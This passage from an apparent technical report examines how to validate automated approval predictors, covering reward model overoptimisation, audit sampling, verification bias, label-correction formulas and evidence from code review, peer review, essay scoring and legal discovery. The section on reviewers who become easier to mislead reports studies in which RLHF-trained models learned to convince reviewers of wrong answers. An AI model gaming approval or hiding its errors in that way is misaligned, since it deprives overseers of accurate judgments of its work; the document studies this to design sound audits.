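Training an agent against a predictor applies the same selection many times. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of people to label comparisons, and trained "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised outputs for the proxy's score, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept improving, but the gold score rose at first and then stalled or fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

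Part of the effect is statistical. Suppose an output's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, error then accounts for half of the highest-scoring output's lead over a typical output. Quality still rises with *n* under these assumptions, but only half as fast as the score. For quality to fall, the most extreme scores must come mainly from error, as when an agent finds a kind of bad answer that the proxy rates very highly.

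*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem in the 2022 experiments. Penalising the trained model for moving away from its original behaviour did not help measurably. The penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given distance from that behaviour, but not the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far more preference data can help. They assume that the quality of possible outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain in true quality is then at most

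σ × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of possible outputs that suit a given request. *K* measures how far optimisation may move the system from its original behaviour. For a given amount of data, optimising beyond the point where *K* matches the logarithm risks overoptimisation without raising the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could achieve grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Multiplying the comparisons by 500 raises that quantity by only 40%, so collecting more of them is an inefficient way to reduce the problem. They leave tests with human preferences, and with systems trained on the proxy's score, to future work.

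### Reviewers who become easier to mislead

The gold model in these experiments stays the same, but human reviewers may make more mistakes as the outputs change. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on a reward model's scores. Reviewers had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer to a reading question or programming problem was correct. After training, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing the reviewers, whose rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

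The training rewarded the models for winning approval, though nobody asked them to mislead anyone. An answer can win approval by being right or by making its errors hard to see. The figures might differ for newer models or for reviewers with more time. But the finding means that even a predictor that matched human verdicts perfectly would be a risky training target, because it and the reviewers could agree 100% of the time while both accepted more and more faulty work.

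### What a validation sample must contain

A team that plans to let the predictor select outputs has to validate it on outputs the predictor has selected. The sample must come from the pipeline as the team will run it, with the same agent, threshold, feedback and retry limit. In Cho and Sun's method, each pilot task gets a random threshold and runs until an answer passes, and an expert then judges that answer. The expert's judgment applies to every retry limit that would have released the same answer. The team then uses statistical tests to approve only those combinations of threshold and retry limit whose error rate is convincingly below the maximum it accepts.

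Approving a rule for automating tasks can take many judgments. On the broader set of financial questions, with a 5% error limit, 1,000 judgments were enough to automate an average of 2.5% of tasks, and 5,000 were enough to automate 24.2%. On the difficult questions, 800 judgments were not enough to approve any rule at that limit, although the strictest rule had an observed error rate of 1.5%.

The sample should also keep all attempts at each task together, including the rejected ones. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) warn in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* that a checker reliable on isolated items can accumulate false approvals when a generator searches for outputs the checker will approve. Their method sets its acceptance rule using complete past runs with every attempt correctly labelled. It limits the expected share of false approvals among accepted items, however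 the generator adapts within a run. As with Jung and colleagues' thresholds, the guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the labelled ones.

If the predictor will choose between revisions, the sample needs several versions of the same item, with human verdicts on which is better. Yang and Wang's results suggest that comparing finished changes won't test this. The score that guided the revisions also shouldn't be the only evidence that they worked. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI system revises research papers, and one arm of the experiment hides the AI reviewer's comments and scores from the system and uses them only for evaluation. This prevents the system from adapting to the comments directly, but people still have to check whether the reviewer is right.

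Finally, the team should check some of the accepted items more thoroughly than ordinary reviewers do, for example with a much longer review or a test of what the code does. These items should include work from before and after any training on approval, and reviewers should have the same time for each. If these checks find more faults in the later work while ordinary reviewers approve just as much of it, the agent has become better at winning approval without becoming better at the task.

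## Audit sampling of accepted outputs

Once a team automates approval, people usually see only the items that the predictor rejects or refers to them, so false approvals stay hidden until something breaks. In an audit, a person reviews a sample of the accepted items as if the predictor had not already approved them.

### Verification bias

Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are bad. Predictor A accepts and merges 940 changes, including 60 of the bad ones. Reviewers see only the 60 changes it rejects, and they agree with 40 of the rejections and overturn the other 20. The team's records therefore show that a third of the rejections were wrong, but they don't show that any bad changes were merged. Based on these records, the obvious response would be to make Predictor A more lenient, even though it already accepts most of the bad changes.

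Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. It arises when a test's result determines which cases get a proper check, as when doctors order a biopsy only for patients who test positive. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, warn that auditing mostly a model's low-confidence outputs has a similar effect, because it underrepresents high-confidence errors. They also give a formula for what can be concluded from partial records. Here reviewers have seen 60 changes and found 20 acceptable, so the share of acceptable changes among all 1,000 could be anything from 2%, if all the merged changes are bad, to 96%, if they are all good.

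Items that a system discards can also go unseen. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) studies AI code review, where a tool may list possible faults and then drop the ones it rates as unlikely to be real. Dropping more of them can raise the share of reported faults that are real, but any real faults among the dropped items go unreported. Kwon argues that a run should not count as complete until someone has audited what it dropped. Lawyers sample discarded documents for much the same reason.

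### How many items to audit

Suppose a team audits *n* accepted changes, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean audits is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the audits do find errors, the bound is the rate at which so few errors would turn up only 5% of the time.

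| Errors found | 40 audits | 100 audits | 300 audits | 3,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 7.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| **1** | 11.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| **3** | 18.3% | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.26% |

Predictor A has an error rate of 6.4% among accepted changes, yet an audit of 40 of them would find no false approvals about 7% of the time. An audit of 100 would typically find about 6, which gives an upper bound of 11.5% on the error rate.

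The number of audits needed depends on the error rate the team wants to rule out and hardly at all on how many changes the pipeline produces. The figures in the top row are minimums, because a good predictor can still fail by chance. If a predictor's true error rate is 0.5%, 300 audits will find no errors only 22% of the time, so a team that wants to show a rate below 1% should plan for more than 300.

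The table also applies only if the audits are independent draws. Kwon's review pipeline made 178 claims about code, and the scoring found none wrong. The formula above gives a bound of 1.7%, and Kwon's two-sided version gives about 2.1%. But all the claims came from eight test cases, each run three times, and repeated runs of a case tended to give the same result. Kwon therefore refuses to treat the figure as a bound on the real error rate. Auditing 300 changes from ten tasks would have the same weakness.

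### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every accepted item has the same chance of being audited. The error rate in the sample is then a fair estimate of the error rate among all accepted items, and the bounds in the table apply.

Stratified sampling divides the items into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose 140 of Predictor A's 940 accepted changes alter database tables, and the team audits a larger share of those because it trusts them less.

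| | Database changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 140 | 800 |
| **False approvals among them** | 28 | 32 |
| **Audited** | 70 | 100 |
| **False approvals found, on average** | 14 | 4 |
| **Changes each audit stands for** | 2 | 8 |

Of the 170 audited changes, 18 (10.6%) are false approvals, but this overstates the overall error rate because database changes make up too much of the sample. Each audited database change stands for 2 accepted ones, and each of the others stands for 8. The 14 errors in database changes and 4 in the rest therefore represent an estimated 14 × 2 + 4 × 8 = 60 false approvals, or 6.4% of all accepted changes. The error rate is 20% for database changes and 4% for the rest, which may persuade the team to send all database changes to human reviewers.

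Risk-weighted sampling gives each item its own audit probability, for example one based on a risk score like Meta's. Each error then counts in inverse proportion to that probability:

estimated false approvals = sum over errors found of 1 / (audit probability)

An error in a change with a 50% audit probability counts as 2, and one in a change with a 2% probability counts as 50. Very low probabilities make the estimate erratic, because a single error counted as 50 would add 5.3 percentage points to the error rate of 940 changes. No weighting can recover errors in changes that had zero probability of being audited. An auditor who picks out suspicious changes may find more errors per hour, but those audits have no known probability and can't be used to estimate the error rate. Weighted samples also need their own confidence intervals instead of the bounds above.

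Grouping outputs before sampling doesn't always improve precision. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with the answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels split equally among the groups, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points. Splitting the labels in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.46 points. By the usual formula, a simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal splitting was worse than not grouping. Most answers fell into a few large groups, and equal splitting put too many labels in the small ones. Several models in the study had poorly calibrated confidence scores, but this did not bias the estimates, because the scores only defined the groups and the sampling within each group was random.

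### Stratified validation of search judgments

Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested stratification on models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*. They used three collections that already had human labels and drew labels one at a time until their estimate of the model's agreement with people had a margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa and by mean absolute error, the average gap between the model's relevance grade and the human one. The table gives the average number of human labels needed for Qwen3 30B, one of their three models, when they grouped items by the model's grade.

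| | TREC Robust 2004 | TREC DL 2019 | TREC DL 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean absolute error, random sample** | 824 | 1,152 | 1,175 |
| **Mean absolute error, stratified** | 257 | 855 | 642 |
| **Kappa, random sample** | 950 | 463 | 518 |
| **Kappa, stratified** | 1,512 | 428 | 438 |

For mean absolute error, grouping by grade reduced the number of labels needed for every model and collection. Also grouping by the model's token probability saved up to about 85%, cutting the 824 labels in the first column to as few as 115. For kappa, stratification saved up to 20% on two collections but required more labels than random sampling on the third. The stratified estimates for Qwen on that third collection were also too low, averaging 0.13 to 0.15 when the true kappa was 0.21.

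Merlo and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in that collection, where the models marked over 85% of items as irrelevant. An approval predictor that accepts 94% of changes would create a similar imbalance, so a team that wants to estimate kappa should probably use a random sample. Stratification is more promising for estimating an error rate, because an error rate is an average, like mean absolute error. But the predictor has given every accepted change the same verdict, so the team has to group those changes by something other than the verdict. In this study, the model's probability predicted its errors much less well than the grade it had assigned.

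### Correcting the predictor's approval rate

A team may also want to know what share of all its changes reviewers would accept, without asking them about every change. Predictor A's acceptance rate of 94% is too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such figures with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the predictor's sensitivity, the share of good changes it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad changes it rejects. Solving the previous section's formula for the acceptance rate gives θ, the share of good changes:

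θ = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Predictor A accepts 97.8% of good changes and rejects 40% of bad ones, so

θ = (0.94 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.978 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.378 ≈ 0.90

The corrected rate matches the reviewers' true approval rate. In practice, the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and the correction's small denominator magnifies any error in those estimates. A test on 200 changes contains about 20 that reviewers reject, so the estimated specificity could be from 22% to 61% (see the section on agreement rates), which puts the corrected approval rate between 81% and 94%. Ignoring the predictor and counting how many of the 200 changes reviewers accepted would give a narrower interval, from about 85% to 93%.

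Choi and colleagues derive a ratio that compares the two methods, assuming unlimited free model verdicts and the best possible split of human labels between good and bad items. For Predictor A the ratio is 0.39, so the correction needs about 2.6 times as many human labels as a random audit of the same precision. The stricter predictor has a lower ratio, 0.33, because it wrongly rejects so many good changes.

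Real judges often fail to beat human-only evaluation too. Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's answers. The correction saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but the ratio was only 0.25. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges. None beat human-only evaluation on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval. By their formula, if half of the items are good, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items must be right about 85% of the time to save labels. If 90% are good, it must be right about 93% of the time.

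The correction has an advantage when the mix of good and bad changes shifts. If 10 of 1,000 changes are bad, Predictor A accepts 97.4%, and the same formula correctly gives 99%. The formula goes wrong when bad changes become harder to detect. In the previous section's example of repeated repairs, the share of good changes fell to 85% while Predictor A accepted 95.1%. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives 93%.

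The correction can also go wrong when a team applies the same one to several agents. In the section on biases, Predictor A favoured long descriptions and accepted 92% of agent X's changes and 96% of agent Y's, while reviewers would accept 91% and 89%. Applying the overall sensitivity and specificity to both agents gives 85% for X and 95% for Y. The predictor had already wrongly ranked Y above X, and the correction widens the gap from 4 points to 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that sharing human labels across models needs justification and shouldn't be the default.

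### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also combines many model verdicts with a few human ones. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the human labels measure the judge's systematic error, which the method then removes:

estimate = average model verdict on all items + average of (human verdict − model verdict) on audited items

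Suppose a team audits 200 of the 1,000 changes at random, both accepted and rejected, and finds 12 false approvals and 4 false rejections. The average difference is (4 − 12) / 200, or −4 percentage points, so the estimate is 94% − 4% = 90%. The audited changes must come from the same stream as the rest, because the method assumes the predictor's average error is the same in both groups.

How many human labels this saves depends on how well the model predicts human verdicts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for a closely related method. If a study without a model would need *n* human labels, then even with unlimited model verdicts it still needs at least

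*n* × (1 − *R*²)

where *R* is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the human ones. With an *R*² of 0.7, a study that needed 200 human labels could manage with 65 if the model also judged 2,000 items. Predictor A's correlation with reviewers is 0.48, so its *R*² is only 0.23, and the minimum is about 154. Reaching it requires giving the predictor's verdicts a weight of about 0.6 in the estimate. With full weight, as in the formula above, the minimum is about 174.

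Kim also suggests moving human labels to the kinds of item on which the model is less reliable. In one example, with two groups of 500 items and *R*² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best split uses 33 human labels in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. A poor split needs 195 labels for the same precision, but a single audit rate for both groups needs only about 101, so the best split saves little compared with a single rate.

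Results on real data are mixed. In a case study in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the judge was off by about 13 percentage points, yet the corrected confidence intervals were valid and 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), giving weakly correlated judges full weight made the estimates up to 1.8 times as variable as those from human labels alone, and tuning the weight brought the variability back to roughly the human-only level. *The RAT* (2026) found that many labels from a judge with a lot of false positives couldn't replace even a modest number of human labels.

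In these methods, a poor judge makes the estimates less precise, but random audits still prevent bias. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this with judges that were biased, made highly correlated errors, or all failed on the same 8% of items. Its estimates stayed valid in every case. They also remain valid however often a team checks the results, so the method suits continuous auditing.

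A predictor's verdicts alone can't reduce the number of human reviews needed to estimate the error rate among accepted changes. The predictor's verdict on all of those changes is "accept", so it doesn't correlate with reviewers' verdicts within that group. To get by with fewer reviews, the team would need the predictor's probabilities or another model's verdicts.

### When audits are recent enough

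An audit describes the period in which the team made it. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks when past audits justify making decisions automatically today. The setting is a fraud department that scores each payment. It can approve payments with low scores automatically, block those with high scores and send the rest to analysts. For approvals, Deng's procedure works as follows:

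1. Before looking at any audit results, fix a limit on the share of fraud among automatically approved payments, and the most that this share could rise per day.
2. Audit a random sample of payments and wait for the outcomes, since fraud often comes to light later.
3. For each possible score threshold, calculate an upper bound on the share of fraud below it from the audits. Add the largest daily rise multiplied by the average age of the audits.
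4. Use the highest threshold at which the total is within the limit, and send people the payments that no rule covers.

On one day in a dataset of online payments, the team would have had 6,643 audits with an average age of 15.2 days. Of these, 85 had found fraud, a rate of 1.3% with an upper bound of 1.91%. The bound from a single test would have been about 1.5%, but Deng's is wider because it has to hold for every threshold and day simultaneously. With a limit of 2% and no allowance for the age of the audits, the procedure approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts had to decide the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones. The actual fraud rate among the approved payments was 1.5%. Allowing for a rise in the fraud rate of even 0.01 percentage points per day would have increased the bound to 2.06%, and this threshold would have failed.

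Deng ran the procedure on three public datasets. The periods in the table are days for the online payments, hours for the card payments and the dataset's own time steps for bitcoin, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

| | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit on fraud among approvals** | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Audit rate** | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Automated, no allowance for age** | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
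| **Human reviews, including audits** | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| **Automated, fraud may rise by 1% of the limit per period** | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| **Automated, by 2.5% of the limit** | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| **Automated, by 10% of the limit** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no allowance for age, the average share of fraud among automatic approvals stayed below all three limits, but in the bitcoin data about a fifth of the results for individual periods exceeded their limit. For card payments, automation ranged from about 33% to 96% depending on which payments the random audits included.

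More auditing can either reduce or increase the workload. Auditing 5% of online payments left analysts with 27.0% of payments to review, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits took up so much of the analysts' time.

The hardest number to choose is the allowance for age. Deng proves that no procedure can guarantee today's error rate if unseen outcomes could change without limit, so an organisation must assume a maximum rate of change. In a simulation where fraud was rising, ignoring the rise led the procedure to approve unsafe rules up to 99.96% of the time, compared with at most 4.1% when the allowance was right. Too large an allowance means more audits than necessary. With a 1% limit and no errors found, an allowance of half the limit raises the number of audits needed for a single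 test from 299 to 598.

These audits were simulated on existing labels, without real analysts, so the study can't show how the procedure would work in a fraud department. A gradual allowance also fits badly when a development team updates its coding agent, because the error rate may jump overnight and audits of the old agent's work are weak evidence about the new agent's. Starting a new audit sample after each major update is safer.

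### Hiding the predictor's verdict from auditors

Auditors should judge each change without knowing what the predictor decided. An auditor who knows that the predictor accepted a change, or has read its explanation, may check the change less carefully or pass it when unsure. If this led auditors to pass a quarter of the changes they would otherwise have rejected, Predictor A's measured error rate would fall from 6.4% to 4.8%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

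If the audit queue contains only accepted changes, auditors can infer the predictor's verdict even when its scores and comments are hidden. The team should mix in rejected changes and ordinary unreviewed ones. Where possible, the audit should also happen before the merge, since a reviewer may be reluctant to reject something already in the product.

Auditors can also make mistakes without any influence from the predictor. Kwon's first round of hand scoring recorded claims in four runs whose answers were empty. Kwon then rebuilt the scoring method and tested it by adding 12 made-up claims, all of which it rejected. With only 12 items, this shows a detection rate of at least about 75%. A team can check its human auditors in the same way, by adding changes with planted faults.

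### Agreement from a second model

Having a second model check the accepted changes is much cheaper than a human audit, but its agreement rate is a poor measure of how many of them are bad. Suppose the second model would accept 98% of the good changes and 90% of the bad ones among the 940 that Predictor A accepted. It would accept 916 of the 940, or 97.4%. Counting its 24 rejections as Predictor A's errors would give an error rate of 2.6% instead of 6.4%, and 18 of those 24 changes would be good.

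Such lenient checkers are common. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models gave feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then judged that feedback. Most of the models almost always agreed with the feedback, whether or not it was correct. Larger panels suffer from the shared errors described earlier, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that they can amount to only a few effective votes.

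A second model can still help the team choose which changes people review. The team could have a person review all 24 changes that the second model flagged, and audit a random sample of the other 916, which contain 54 of the 60 false approvals.

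## Fields where automated approval has been checked against people

Lawyers, testing companies and radiologists have already had to decide how much of their reviewing a machine could take over. To judge the machine, some compared its verdicts with other people's, some with a senior expert's ruling, and the radiologists with what later happened to the patients. Automated review of software and research papers is newer, and most of the evidence there comes from comparing one verdict with another.

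### Code changes that pass tests

Benchmarks for coding agents usually accept a change if it passes automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, does this for 500 real issues from open-source projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these test results with project maintainers' judgments. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five models (265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed) without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

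To find out how consistent such reviews are, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of them. They did rate about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of changes accepted / 0.68

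The adjustment would give a model a score of 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points below their test pass rates with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. Even allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so by METR's own figures the adjusted gap could be anywhere from roughly 16 to 29 points. METR's error margin for the gap doesn't include this uncertainty. Even so, the tests were clearly more lenient than the maintainers, who rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the issue at all.

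Tests can also be too strict. Among 27 issues where a model's change failed the tests, METR found only one where a maintainer would have accepted it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives a reason to expect more such cases elsewhere. Developers often write a test to check their own fix, and that test may fail a different fix that works equally well.

METR does not claim that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. METR's conclusion is about how to read benchmark scores and does not support merging changes on test results alone. Meta's review system, described earlier, lets a model accept a change only if every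 part of it is of a type the company lists as safe.

### Research papers and conference decisions

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers also built an automated reviewer to grade the papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer's current version, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini. The model writes five separate reviews of a paper, each based on the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as a senior reviewer and makes a decision from all five.

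Yamada and colleagues compared the model's decisions with ICLR's. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a second set from 2025, whose outcomes the model could not have seen in training. Their human baseline came from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers.

| | One NeurIPS committee against the other | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, 2025 |
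|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced accuracy** | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| **Accuracy** | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| **F1 score for acceptances** | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| **Share of rejected papers it accepts** | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| **Share of accepted papers it rejects** | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Yamada and colleagues describe the automated reviewer as performing on par with people, and its balanced accuracy supports that. But its false acceptance and false rejection rates for 2025 are the reverse of a human committee's. The automated reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejects, whereas a human committee rejects about half of the papers that another committee accepts.

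ICLR accepted 32% of its main-conference submissions in 2025. At that rate, 320 of 1,000 submissions would be good papers. The automated reviewer would accept about 266 of them and 354 of the other 680, so 57% of its acceptances would be false approvals. A committee with the NeurIPS error rates would accept about 269 papers, and 43% of them would be false approvals.

The F1 scores, on which the automated reviewer appears to beat people, are even less informative. F1 rises when a larger share of the papers are acceptable, and 44% of the 2025 sample were. Accepting every paper in that sample would give an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.49 for people and 0.67 for the automated reviewer. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the two conferences had different submissions, which makes the comparison inexact.

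Progress on this measure has been modest since the first version. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reported a balanced accuracy of 65% on 500 ICLR papers from 2022. When an independent team tried that version for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers the system had written. The team thought the reviews lacked the depth that academic evaluation needs.

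Other automated reviewers come fairly close to people on final decisions. The model in *ReviewerToo* (2025) matched 81.8% of decisions on 1,963 ICLR submissions, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The human reviewers had an advantage because the conference had used their reviews to make those decisions. In *AiraXiv* (2026), an AI reviewer scored the accepted paper higher than the rejected one in 78% of pairs.

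Reviewers write criticisms as well as making decisions, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared the criticisms made by AI and human reviewers. For the study, 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms in reviews of papers from Nature journals. GPT-5.2 did better than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper on a combined measure of quality, although AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms. Two AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for two people, so a panel of AI reviewers would probably notice a narrower range of problems than a panel of people. The study concludes that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

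Yamada and colleagues used their automated reviewer to compare versions of the AI Scientist. Their finding that newer language models write better papers is based on its scores, so some of the trend could come from preferences the reviewer shares with those models. They used human reviewers to show that the system's work could pass peer review.

A research team submitted three AI-generated papers to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' consent. Team members had selected the most promising outputs at each stage but had not edited the papers. The workshop's reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted, although the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. The team judged that none of the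 three was good enough for the main conference.

### Essay scores

Testing organisations compare essay-scoring software with trained human raters. The usual measure, quadratic weighted kappa, counts each disagreement by the square of its size, as Krippendorff's alpha does with numerical scores:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between paired scores) / (average squared difference if the pairs were shuffled)

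The best-known criteria come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. On agreement, they ask for the following:

- The weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should not be much lower than the weighted kappa between two human raters.
- The machine's average score should be close to the raters' average, both overall and within subgroups of test-takers.

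A weighted kappa of 0.70 allows for many small errors. If the machine's scores and the rater's have the same average and a standard deviation of 1 point each, randomly paired scores would have an average squared difference of 2. A kappa of 0.70 then corresponds to an average squared difference of 0.6. A machine could reach this level by differing from the rater by one point on 60% of essays and matching on the rest.

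Whether that is good enough depends partly on how well the raters agree with each other, which the second criterion accounts for. The fixed minimum is necessary because a machine could match raters who barely agree with each other and still be useless, which is also a problem with the replacement tests described earlier.

The subgroup check finds errors that cancel out across groups. Suppose the machine scores native speakers 0.3 points too low on average and an equally large group of second-language writers 0.3 points too high. Its overall average would be right, and its kappa might still be above 0.70, but second-language writers would have an unfair advantage in a test that may decide who gets a university place.

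Besides comparing automated and human scores, Williamson and colleagues asked whether automated scores relate as expected to independent measures, such as other evidence of a student's writing ability, and whether the results hold across different tasks and versions of a test. They also considered whether the software's abilities suit the test's purpose and what effects its use would have. Their guidelines for high-stakes tests cover software that complements human scoring, so meeting them doesn't justify replacing human raters.

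Testing organisations still often decide whether to use a scoring model by checking whether its agreement statistics pass set thresholds. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, which concerns state school tests scored by a combination of machines and people, includes exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its measures. A 2012 comparison of eight commercial systems claimed that they graded much as people do, but critics continued to dispute this.

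### Documents in lawsuits and investigations

In American lawsuits and government investigations, a party has to hand over the documents that are relevant to a request, which lawyers call responsive documents. When Verizon bought the telephone company MCI, 225 attorneys spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million items to answer a request from the Department of Justice, at a cost of $13.6 million.

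*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) used that review to test whether software could do the same work. Two teams, each of five experienced reviewers, reviewed the same random sample of 5,000 documents again without knowing the original decisions. Two commercial systems classified the whole collection of about 1.8 million usable records. The table compares all four with the original review, using kappas calculated from the published counts.

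| | Team A | Team B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the original review** | 75.6% | 72.0% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| **Share of originally responsive documents found** | 48.8% | 53.9% | 45.8% | 52.7% |
| **Share of selected documents that were originally responsive** | 19.7% | 18.3% | 27.1% | 29.5% |

The two human teams agreed with each other on 70.3% of the documents, with a kappa of 0.24. The original reviewers had marked only 9.8% of the sample as responsive, so a rule that marked nothing as responsive would have agreed with them 90.2% of the time, more than any team or system. The other rows are better evidence, and they show that the systems found about as many of the originally responsive documents as the teams did and selected fewer other documents.

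Roitblat and colleagues concluded that software can be a reasonable substitute for human review. They chose agreement between human reviews as their standard because the law requires a reasonable inquiry, not a perfect one. They suggested that the systems may have agreed with the original review more than the teams did because software is more consistent than people. Richie and colleagues' simulations also showed this effect.

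However, the result depends heavily on the original review. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) recalculated the teams' scores using a different reference. Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and co-author of the study, had settled the 1,487 cases in which the two teams disagreed. Team A's F1 score rose from 28.1% against the original review to 68.0% against the new reference. Some of the increase arises because the new reference includes every verdict on which the teams agreed. But changing the reference made far more difference than choosing between people and software, and Grossman and Cormack called the comparison inconclusive. They couldn't score the systems against the new reference because one of them had learned from it.

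Grossman and Cormack used a stronger reference for their own comparison, taken from a 2009 exercise run by TREC, a series of conferences on information retrieval. The exercise used mock legal requests and 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Law students or professional reviewers first judged a sample of documents for each request. Participating teams could appeal any judgment, and a senior lawyer made the final decision, so a machine could be counted as correct when it disagreed with a human reviewer.

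| Average over five requests | Technology-assisted review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of responsive documents found** | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| **Share of selected documents that were responsive** | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| **F1 score** | 80.0% | 36.0% |

The difference in documents found was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. The results also varied by request. For a request about financial forecasts, technology-assisted review found 86.5% of the responsive documents and the professional reviewers found 25.2%. For one about football, there was no meaningful difference.

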